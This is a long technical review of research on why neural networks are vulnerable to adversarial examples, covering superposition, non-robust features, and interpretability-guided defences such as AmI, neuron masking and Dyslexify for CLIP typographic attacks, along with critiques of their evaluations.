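If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, nudging one of them by 0.05 moves the target's reading by only 0.005, but nudging all 50 by that amount moves it by 0.25. The nudges use a budget of $0.05\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.35, and the vector of overlaps has a length of $0.1\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.71. Their product, 0.25, is the largest shift that nudging these features can produce within that budget.

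The attacker could move the reading further, by 0.35, by using the whole budget on the target feature. But changing that feature directly is more likely to change what the input shows, and therefore the correct answer. When features overlap, the attacker can instead raise the reading for "gibbon" in a picture of a panda by changing features unrelated to gibbons.

### Toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this idea on very small networks. Each network compresses a list of artificial features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list:

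$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ holds the thresholds, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ contains every overlap between feature directions. Without superposition, its row for the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, some of those zeros become small positive or negative numbers, which an attacker can exploit.

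Elhage and colleagues controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were. When most features are present at once, the network represents only as many as it has dimensions. As features become sparser, it represents more of them, and they overlap. The attacks could change an input by up to one tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

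Geometry helps to explain why overlap and vulnerability go together. If feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly, the squared length of each row of $W^{\top}W$ equals the number of features per dimension, which is 5 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Ignoring the ReLU and the thresholds, the best attack on one feature can cause five times the squared error that it would cause in a network without overlap.

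Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but removing all of it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length, too large to count as small changes. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. They pointed out that superposition would explain why robust networks are less accurate and easier to interpret, since such networks would have given up some features to avoid overlap. But researchers already knew of both patterns, and other theories explain them too.

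Three years later, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks, each with a different level of sparsity, to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Sparsity also changes the test inputs, which makes the networks harder to compare, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because sparser inputs leave fewer active units for an attack to use.

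To test whether robustness also affects overlap, Gorton and Lewis trained the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The networks became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

The number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain two of Gorton and Lewis's results. First, vulnerability dipped at the level of sparsity where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This may be because raising one feature in such a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. Second, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

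### Why the arrangement matters

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how the arrangement of overlapping features affects a small classifier. The classifier's input has a block of numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The researchers can therefore recompute the correct class after an attack, which nobody can do exactly for a photograph.

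The network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and reads class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. To move the decision from class $j$ to class $k$, the best attack under a Euclidean budget is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

This result comes from applying the earlier one to the difference between two readings. In the trained networks, each class's inputs enter along nearly the same direction the network uses to read that class. The attack therefore changes the inputs of every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes other than its source and target.

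An example from their appendix has three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If class 3 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, it overlaps equally with both, and changing class 3's inputs doesn't help an attack from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the attack also lowers class 3's inputs, and the same budget widens the gap between classes 1 and 2 by about 41% more. The second network is therefore easier to attack, even though both store three features in two dimensions.

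Gradient attacks on the trained classifiers closely matched the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In networks with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. The number of classes alone can't explain the drop, because a network with five dimensions kept 87.2% robust accuracy with ten classes.

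The same experiments suggest why an attack built for one network often works on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim it is necessary.

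### Less overlap in an image classifier

Superposition is hard to avoid in real classifiers. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, scores the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection from only 512 numbers, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class outputs of vision transformers that they trained on CIFAR-10. As they increased the layer's width from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions (the absolute value of their cosine similarity) fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

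At two dimensions, the attacks followed the overlaps closely. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the reading for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the geometry. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes that were neither the source nor the target was 0.89, but at ten dimensions it was only 0.16.

But the networks with less overlap were hardly more robust. When the attacker could change each colour value by 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% at the narrowest width and 13.8% at the widest. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, so the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%.

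Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of the network being too small. Wider networks were more accurate on blurred and noisy images, but not under attack. The figures are also discouraging for defenders, because spreading out the class directions removed most of the overlap in the one place where the researchers could measure it directly, and the attacks still worked. The attacks may have exploited overlap in earlier layers, or some other weakness.

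### ResNet-18 and the reconstruction error of SAEs

Nobody knows the true feature directions in earlier layers, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis estimated it from the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they trained on the activations of ResNet-18 models. Other researchers had adversarially trained these models on ImageNet with attacks of different sizes. If a layer packs in more features, an SAE limited to a fixed number of active features should reconstruct the activations less accurately. The error was lower for more robust ResNets.

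Gorton and Lewis conclude that making ResNet-18 more robust reduces superposition. They did not test whether reducing superposition makes the network more robust, because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. A defender needs the result of that test, since adversarial training might reduce superposition as a side effect and protect the network in some other way.

The reconstruction error might also fall for a reason other than superposition. Gorton and Lewis write that they could not think of one, but Shi, Li and colleagues object in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), that nobody has tested the possible confounds.

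Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, one normally and one on attacked word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. SAEs reconstructed the adversarially trained copy's activations with 2.65% less error, which agrees with the result for ResNet-18. But adversarial training also concentrated the variation in the activations into fewer directions. This could explain the lower error, because such activations can be easier to compress whether or not the features overlap less.

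That concentration could even make interference worse. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a standard penalty on large parameters) cut the directions needed to describe most of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A lower SAE error is therefore weak evidence of less interference.

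Gorton and Lewis also looked for interference in the attacks. An attack that works through many overlapping features should activate more of them than a clean image does. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many SAE features as clean images did, which fits the hypothesis. A single-step attack activated only 2% more. Features from an SAE trained on clean images can be unstable when the input changes, so some of the extra activity may come from the SAE rather than the network.

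There is also some doubt about which network's activations the SAEs were trained on. The paper gives the widths of the network's four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels, which match the larger ResNet-50, whereas the stages of a standard ResNet-18 have 64 to 512.

### A measure based on entropy

Bereska called for a measure of superposition in a 2024 research programme. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, and their results were more complicated than the hypothesis predicts.

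Their measure also begins with an SAE, but it uses the SAE's activations rather than its error. Let $z_{i,s}$ be the activation of SAE feature $i$ on sample $s$. The feature's share of all the activation is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}.$$

The entropy of these shares, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is higher when many features have similar shares. Its exponential gives an effective number of features, $F$, and dividing by the number of neurons in the layer, $N$, gives the measure of superposition:

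$$\psi = \frac{F}{N} = \frac{e^{H}}{N}.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE finds four features. If each feature accounts for a quarter of the activation, $F$ is 4 and $\psi$ is 2. If one accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2 and $\psi$ about 0.6. Rare and weak features add little to $F$, so the measure depends less on the size of the SAE's dictionary. In toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights.

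Bereska and colleagues then adversarially trained networks of different sizes on tasks of different difficulty. The effective number of features grew to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten, with the largest drops in the early layers. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced the number every time.

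The researchers summarised each network with a slope, which is the change in effective features, as a fraction of the original number, per unit of attack size $\epsilon$. A slope of −1 would mean that training with $\epsilon = 0.3$ removed about 30% of the features. Two trends stood out in the networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes:

- Harder tasks made the slope more negative. Each step up a four-point scale of difficulty, from two classes to ten, lowered it by 0.745, with a standard error of 0.122.
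- Wider networks had more positive slopes. The slope rose by 0.220, with a standard error of 0.037, for each unit of width on a logarithmic scale. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.

The effect of width was much larger in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the slope rose by 31.0 per unit of log width. This estimate comes from only four widths, but the four points lie close to a straight line. At the standard width, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times their original number.

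Bereska and colleagues call the two outcomes abundance, where a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, and scarcity, where a network that is already full has to drop some features. They admit that parts of the data don't fit this account. With three classes, for instance, moderate adversarial training added features, but stronger training reduced the number below where it had started.

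### Can both results be right?

Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in robust ResNet-18 models, while Bereska and colleagues found more features in the late layers of theirs. The two results may be compatible because the studies used different measures. Gorton and Lewis measured the error of an SAE limited to 16 features at a time, which depends heavily on how many features it takes to represent each image. Bereska and colleagues measured entropy, which depends on how many features the network uses across all the images.

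If an ordinary network used 100 features over the whole dataset and about 30 on each image, while a robust one used 200 features but only about 10 on each image, the robust network would have a higher effective number of features and the SAE would reconstruct its activations more accurately. The robust network would therefore appear to have more superposition by the first measure but less by the second.

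The difference in tasks could also explain the disagreement. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten. The same architecture could be short of capacity on the first task and have plenty on the second. GPT-2 Small would probably be short of capacity too, because it has to predict all kinds of text. On a task of choosing between two names, Elimadi found 1,196 active SAE features in the robust copy, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one.

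Bereska and colleagues do not compare their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, so this reconciliation is a guess. Applying both measures to the same networks would test it. If the difference in tasks explains the conflicting results, the entropy measure should fall in the robust ImageNet models, and the SAE error should rise in the late layers of the wide CIFAR-10 models. If the measures respond to different things, they should disagree even on the same network.

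Abundance is a problem for the hypothesis because a network can become more robust while its effective number of features grows. A defender therefore can't judge a repair by whether the number of features has gone down. But abundance doesn't rule out overlap as the mechanism of attack. The entropy measure doesn't take into account the angles between features, and networks with the same number of features can differ in how easy they are to attack. A wide layer might also gain features and still have fewer features than neurons, so none would need to overlap.

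### Non-robust features

A different explanation attributes the weakness to what a network has learned rather than how it stores it. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can destroy or reverse. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these features. People don't notice them, so when an attack changes them, the network's mistake seems mysterious.

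The evidence for this account includes an experiment that Gorton and Lewis list among the facts a theory of adversarial examples has to explain. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. An image that a person would see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered images correctly. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the alterations contained real patterns of the wrong class, which the new network learned.

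Gorton and Lewis suggest an explanation based on superposition, in which the attack activates interfering combinations of useful circuits and the new network learns from those. This seems to require the old and new networks to have similar overlaps, since otherwise the new network would not interpret the alterations as the old one did. Such similarity is possible, since Stevinson and colleagues found in their transfer experiments that networks trained on strongly correlated data arrived at similar arrangements. The non-robust-features account doesn't need this assumption, because on that account the patterns are in the images.

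A network with no overlapping features would be safe from these attacks if superposition were the only cause, but it would still be vulnerable if non-robust features were the cause, because it would accurately detect patterns that an attacker can easily change. Stevinson and colleagues are closer to the superposition view. They argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how its direction relates to the directions that decide the class. They present this as a complement to the earlier explanations, and both causes could operate in the same network.

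### An experiment that combines the two

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition.

Elimadi tested this in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the same numbers Gorton and Lewis had used. Elimadi designed 30 features to be robust, with values up to 6, and the other 70 to be non-robust, with values up to only 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

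The match is exact, but the design of the experiment makes it likely. Elimadi set the attack budget at 10% of the average length of an input, and the large features account for nearly all of that length. The budget is therefore about 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the sparsity. This is roughly five to seven times the highest value a non-robust feature can reach, so an attacker could erase every non-robust feature present in a typical input and still have about half the budget left.

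Training also puts little pressure on the network to keep these features. The loss squares each error, so dropping a feature of size 0.2 increases it about 900 times less than dropping one of size 6. Under attack, the small features carry almost no reliable information, so the network does best by ignoring them. The experiment confirms that adversarial training removes features that the attack can overwhelm, but it doesn't show that the brittle features in a real image classifier are like this. A more informative version would vary the size of the small features from well below the attack budget to well above it, and measure the size at which the network starts to keep them.

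Elimadi also ran a version in which all the features had the same range of values. Adversarial training again made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, but Elimadi had chosen the range of sparsity because the effect appeared there. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the kept ones, but computes interference from $WW^{\top}$, a 20-by-20 matrix that compares neurons. The overlaps between the 100 features are in $W^{\top}W$, so the published formula does not support that conclusion.

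Elimadi presents the result as an addition to the superposition hypothesis, but it could equally be evidence against the hypothesis. If a network becomes robust by dropping brittle features, it will have fewer features to store and so less superposition. Robustness and low superposition would then appear together even if overlap had never helped an attacker. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, which had no adversarial training, became more vulnerable as superposition increased, which is some evidence that overlap itself contributes to vulnerability. No comparable experiment exists for a full-sized network.

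### What each account would repair

If non-robust features are the cause, a defender has to stop the network from relying on them. Adversarial training does this without anyone identifying the features. Interpretability could help by finding them, so that the defender could remove them from the model or its training data. Both approaches would make the network less accurate on ordinary inputs, because these features predict the label. Giving each feature its own dimension would not help, because the network would still rely on it.

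If overlap is the cause, a defence can in principle keep the network's features and change only how the network stores them. The defender might widen a layer, penalise overlap during training, or separate only the directions that an attack uses. Stevinson and colleagues tried something like this third option in their small classifier, forcing one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, but they could still exploit the overlaps among the remaining classes.

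These repairs also reduce a model's capacity, which Gorton and Lewis regard as unavoidable if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Giving every feature its own dimension in a large language model could require layers many times wider than they are now.

The most direct test would be to reduce overlap in a full-sized network while keeping its features and training data the same. Improved robustness would be strong evidence that superposition is a cause of vulnerability, while no improvement would make other explanations, such as non-robust features, more likely. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that making features in a language model closer to orthogonal made targeted interventions on them more reliable, but it did not establish whether the same change would make the model harder to attack.

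Such a test would also need a comparison with changes that ignore the features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kong and colleagues split neurons into several sparser ones, without adding parameters, so that fewer features would overlap. This made the networks more accurate, but splitting at random improved accuracy almost as much.

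## Masking and strengthening components in image models

A defender can try to repair a network without knowing whether overlapping features or non-robust ones made it vulnerable. If some neurons or attention heads carry an attack and others carry the evidence for the right answer, weakening the first group might be enough. Researchers have tried this in image models in several ways. This section compares three of their repairs, chosen because other people have since tested them. None of the three retrains the network.

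### Strengthening the neurons for facial features

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that when a face recognition network correctly names the person in a photograph, it probably relies on features people can see, such as the eyes and nose. An adversarial example leaves these features almost unchanged, so the network's new answer must come from something else. The paper's method, AmI, strengthens the neurons that respond to the visible features and weakens the others. It then rejects any image on which the altered network and the original disagree.

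To find the neurons for the nose, AmI pastes other people's noses onto a face and keeps the neurons whose activations change by more than the median for their layer. It also pastes that face's nose onto other people and keeps the neurons whose activations change by no more than the median. Neurons that pass both tests are "witnesses" for the nose. Tao and colleagues used ten faces to find witnesses for the nose, the mouth and each eye. In VGG-Face, a widely used face recogniser, each layer has between 64 and 4,096 neurons, but fewer than 20 were witnesses for any one attribute.

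AmI changes the activation $v$ of a witness to

$$v' = \epsilon v + \Big(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\Big)v ,$$

and the activation of any other neuron that exceeds the witnesses' mean $\mu$ to

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\, v ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer. Here $\epsilon$ is a strengthening factor, not the attack limit. The published settings are $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 60$ and $\epsilon = 1.15$. With these, a witness one standard deviation above the minimum grows by about 17%, and another neuron one standard deviation above the mean shrinks by 1%. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more.

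Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of adversarial examples from seven attacks and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary photographs. Feature squeezing, another detector that reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it, caught 55% and wrongly rejected 23.32%.

In ablations by Tao and colleagues, strengthening the witnesses alone caught only 8% to 19% of the attacks that add a patch or a pair of glasses to the face, while weakening the other neurons alone caught 71% to 97%. The weakening step also crops the non-witness activations in some layers and stretches them back to size. Because it does this to nearly every neuron in those layers, it might have worked about as well with a different choice of witnesses. Tao and colleagues did not test randomly chosen witnesses.

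### Carlini's attack and the replies to it

Carlini (2019) answered the title question of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* with a one-word abstract, "No." Tao and colleagues had not published a threat model, but they told Carlini privately that they meant an attacker who changes each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit.

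Carlini kept to that limit and built each attack against the original network alone. The attack picks a wrong identity at random and makes an image that the original network assigns to that identity with high confidence. It repeats this with other identities until the altered network gives the same wrong answer. Every attack eventually succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI therefore detected 0% of these untargeted attacks (attacks that accept any wrong answer), while rejecting 9.9% of ordinary photographs.

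The figures of 94% and 0% are compatible. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI stopped about 97% of them. But an attacker needs only one image that gets through, and can look for it on a private copy of the system.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, raised two objections to Carlini's test. One is that it left out most of the possible outcomes. They distinguish five, depending on the true identity and the answers of the two networks:

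| Original network | Altered network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | AmI correctly accepts the image |
| Right | Wrong | False alarm |
| Wrong | Right | AmI catches the attack |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | AmI misses the attack |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | AmI catches the attack |

Carlini reported only images from the fourth row. This selection does little to weaken the result as a security test, because an attacker discards the images that AmI detects and uses one that it misses. It would be a fair objection to a study of average detection.

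The other objection concerns $\beta$, because Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the original results with the published value of 60. AmI caught only 19% to 66% of the attacks they reran, and they matched the published figures only by choosing a separate $\beta$ for each attack, between 8 and 19. They then reran Carlini's method and collected four images that AmI missed at 60. AmI caught all four when they set $\beta$ to 5.

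This finding counts against AmI more than against Carlini's criticism of it, because a defender has to choose $\beta$ before knowing the attack. The four images were also selected for getting past AmI with $\beta$ at 60, and Ma and colleagues did not repeat the search with $\beta$ at 5.

Two of the three researchers later published counts for the lower setting in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025). With $\beta$ at 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 attack images that the network had classified correctly. The rate for untouched photographs could be different. Because AmI flagged nearly every image in the test, its catching all the successful attacks is little evidence that it can tell them apart from other images. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results varied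 with the operating system and the software library they ran it on.

Carlini's conclusion therefore stands, and according to the replies, the original detection rates depended on tuning. It is less clear whether the idea behind AmI was wrong. Carlini's images still succeeded after a modest boost to the witness neurons, which could mean that attacks work through those neurons after all or that the boost was too weak to matter. Either way, the plausibility of the idea did not indicate whether the defence worked. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which broke a different image defence, calls arguments from interpretability "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

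### Masking neurons by class

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, try to correct the network's answer instead of rejecting the image. They first measured how attacks change the activation of the neurons most important to each class in five CIFAR-10 classifiers. When an attack succeeded, the neurons for the right class became 33% less active on average, and those for the wrongly predicted class became 33% more active. Other neurons changed by less than 1%. When an attack failed, the neurons for the right class lost even more activation (48%), but those for the other classes did not become more active. They concluded that a defence should stop activation from shifting to the wrong class's neurons.

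They rank the neurons for each class in one of two ways. Leave-one-out ranking switches off neuron $j$ and measures how far the score of class $c$ falls on images of that class:

$$\Delta_c^{[j]} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,:\,y=c}\big[f_c(x) - f_c^{[j]}(x)\big],$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for the class and $f_c^{[j]}$ is the score without the neuron.

The alternative uses CLIP-Dissect, a tool for labelling neurons. It relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP rates how well each training image $x_i$ fits the name of class $c$:

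$$P_{ic} = E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(c),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ turn the image and the name into lists of numbers. A neuron is important to "dog" if its activations across the training images resemble CLIP's ratings for "dog". This ranking took about 2 minutes for 512 neurons, against 28 for leave-one-out.

The defence then runs the network twice on every image. The first pass guesses the class from a slightly noisy copy:

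$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\, f(x+\nu)\right), \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_d^2 I).$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because $\tau$ is only 0.01, nearly all the probability goes to one class. The second pass uses the guess to mask a late layer of the network:

$$\text{prediction} = h\big(m\hat{y}\odot A(x)\big).$$

Here $A(x)$ is the layer's activations, $h$ is the rest of the network, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's activation by its mask value. The matrix $m$ has a 1 wherever a neuron is among the top $k$ for a class and a 0 elsewhere. If the first pass gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%, a neuron in the top $k$ only for "cat" keeps 99% of its activation, and one in the top $k$ only for "dog" keeps 1%. On CIFAR-10 the defence keeps 50 neurons per class out of 512 or 640.

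Kulkarni and Weng acknowledge that if the first guess is wrong, the mask protects the neurons of the wrong class. They add the noise because it can undo an attack that only just succeeds.

### What the ablation shows

Kulkarni and Weng tested each part of their defence on a large CIFAR-10 classifier, with adversarial perturbations limited to 8/255. The base network, like all the others they defended, had already been adversarially trained.

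They measured robust accuracy in two ways. The first was accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which they aimed at the defended network. The second was worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the defended network classifies it correctly under each of nine attacks. Six of the nine were built on the undefended network and then tried on the defended one, to make the first guess wrong.

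| Mask | Noise in first pass | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| None | Yes | 84.93 | 56.19 | 56.14 |
| 50 random neurons | No | 85.23 | 56.14 | 56.12 |
| 50 random neurons | Yes | 85.33 | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect ranking | No | 85.09 | 59.00 | 56.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect ranking | Yes | 84.98 | 60.26 | 57.46 |
| Leave-one-out ranking | No | 85.33 | 58.59 | 56.12 |
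| Leave-one-out ranking | Yes | 85.17 | 59.61 | 57.88 |

Random masks that keep as many neurons as the ranked masks give no benefit, so the benefit of the ranked masks depends on which neurons they keep. Tao and colleagues had no such evidence for AmI.

Without noise, the ranked masks add two to three points under AutoAttack and nothing in the worst case. An attacker could cancel the gain by ignoring the defence and attacking the original network. With noise, the worst-case gain is 1.34 points for CLIP-Dissect and 1.76 for leave-one-out, or 134 and 176 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. Noise without a mask adds only 0.02 points, so the worst-case gain requires both noise and a mask.

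Even this gain may be an overestimate. With the CLIP-Dissect masks, the network was 60.26% accurate under the direct attack but 57.53% accurate under the strongest attack built on the undefended network. An attacker who knows the whole defence should do at least as well as one who ignores it, so the direct attacks probably missed some weaknesses. Kulkarni and Weng checked for one common cause, gradients that mislead the attacker, and found no sign of it.

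The nine attacks also leave out a natural one, which is to attack the noisy first pass alone and then use the resulting images against the full defence. The second row of the table suggests this could work, because strong attacks reduce the noisy network without masks to about the same accuracy as the original network.

Across the other networks they tested, worst-case accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 3.0 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 0.6 to 0.9 on ImageNet. These gains are small compared with what adversarial training had already achieved, and smaller than the gain from using a bigger network. With one training method, moving from a ResNet-18 to a larger WideResNet raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.45% to 57.72%. The defence needs no training, though, and only doubles the running time. Three rival defences that Kulkarni and Weng tested took 2 to 46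 times as long as the undefended network and changed worst-case accuracy by at most half a point.

An independent test found larger effects, but they are hard to interpret. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested the defence against attacks built with CLIP and transferred to other classifiers. The attack success rate fell from 97.9% to 23.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 11.2% on ImageNet, but clean accuracy also fell, from 93.0% to 85.5% and from 76.2% to 52.3% respectively. In Kulkarni and Weng's own tests, masking never reduced clean accuracy by nearly as much. The lower accuracies are typical of adversarially trained networks, so the results may reflect a different base network as well as the masks.

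### Removing the heads that attend to text

CLIP was trained on captioned images, many of which contain writing, and it can confuse a written word with the thing the word names. If someone sticks a note with the word "Goose" on a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. In this threat model, the attacker may add a word to the image and does not have to keep the change small.

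Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP that make it vulnerable to words added to an image. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer with an extra token, the class token, which collects information from the image patches and summarises the whole picture. At every layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read either the object or the added word from the class token. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network, where the attention layers added it.

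They then scored each attention head by how much of its attention goes to text. Let $A_t(x)$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of image $x$, and let $\mathbb{1}(t)$ be 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The score of a head is

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_t \mathbb{1}(t)\,A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)} .$$

Hufe and colleagues scored attention heads by the share of their attention to image patches that fell on text, using 10,000 photographs with a word printed along the bottom. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on patches, including 0.45 on text, the image adds 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 to the head's score.

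Dyslexify tests the heads one at a time, from the highest score down, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. If this improves accuracy on images with misleading words, the head stays removed. Otherwise, Dyslexify restores it. The search stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that don't help.

To check that these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues also gradually weakened them by moving the class token's attention from the patches to itself. The more attention they moved, the less often the model misclassified the image as the written word. Moving attention back to the patches strengthened the attack.

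Dyslexify chose its heads using words in three computer fonts, but the repair also worked in the main tests, which used pictures of notes stuck to real objects. Across five sizes of CLIP and three collections of these pictures, accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary images usually changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, on a collection of aircraft images.

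Hufe and colleagues also tried Dyslexify on a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions. On one set of images, a misleading label cut the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%. On another set, it recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy.

This reduces the models' ability to read. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs with a misleading word for the original model, Dyslexify, and a simple alternative that finds text with a separate program and blurs it. The last column gives accuracy at recognising words from a short list.

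| CLIP model | Heads removed | Original (%) | Dyslexify (%) | Blurred text (%) | Word recognition, before and after Dyslexify (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

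Blurring beats Dyslexify at every size, by 2 to 11 points, hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images, and requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Hufe and colleagues reply that a text detector has to run on every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once and adds nothing to its running time. That may matter in some products, but the comparison favours blurring for a defender who mainly wants robustness.

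They also did not try an attack designed to beat Dyslexify. They say this is not feasible because nobody can compute a gradient for adding a word to a picture. This is not a strong reason, because an attacker could search through words, fonts, sizes and positions by trial and error. One of Kulkarni and Weng's nine attacks used no gradients.

### Later tests of the CLIP repair

A team at the University of Virginia has since rerun Dyslexify twice while developing competing methods. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), Dyslexify chose its heads using only 0.1% of the ImageNet training images and still reached about 67% to 73% accuracy on four collections of attacked pictures. In the team's second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues,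 2026), Dyslexify raised accuracy by 11 to 18 points over the undefended models, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. One of the collections contained neon signs, speech balloons and engraved plates, so the benefit extends beyond paper notes.

The team's own repairs also suppress attention heads but choose them differently. A head can attend to a word without passing it on, so the researchers examine what each head writes to the class token and use gradients to check whether text patches drive that output. In the first paper, this raised Dyslexify's accuracy under attack by a further 6.1 points on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. A more accurate account of the heads seems to have produced a better repair.

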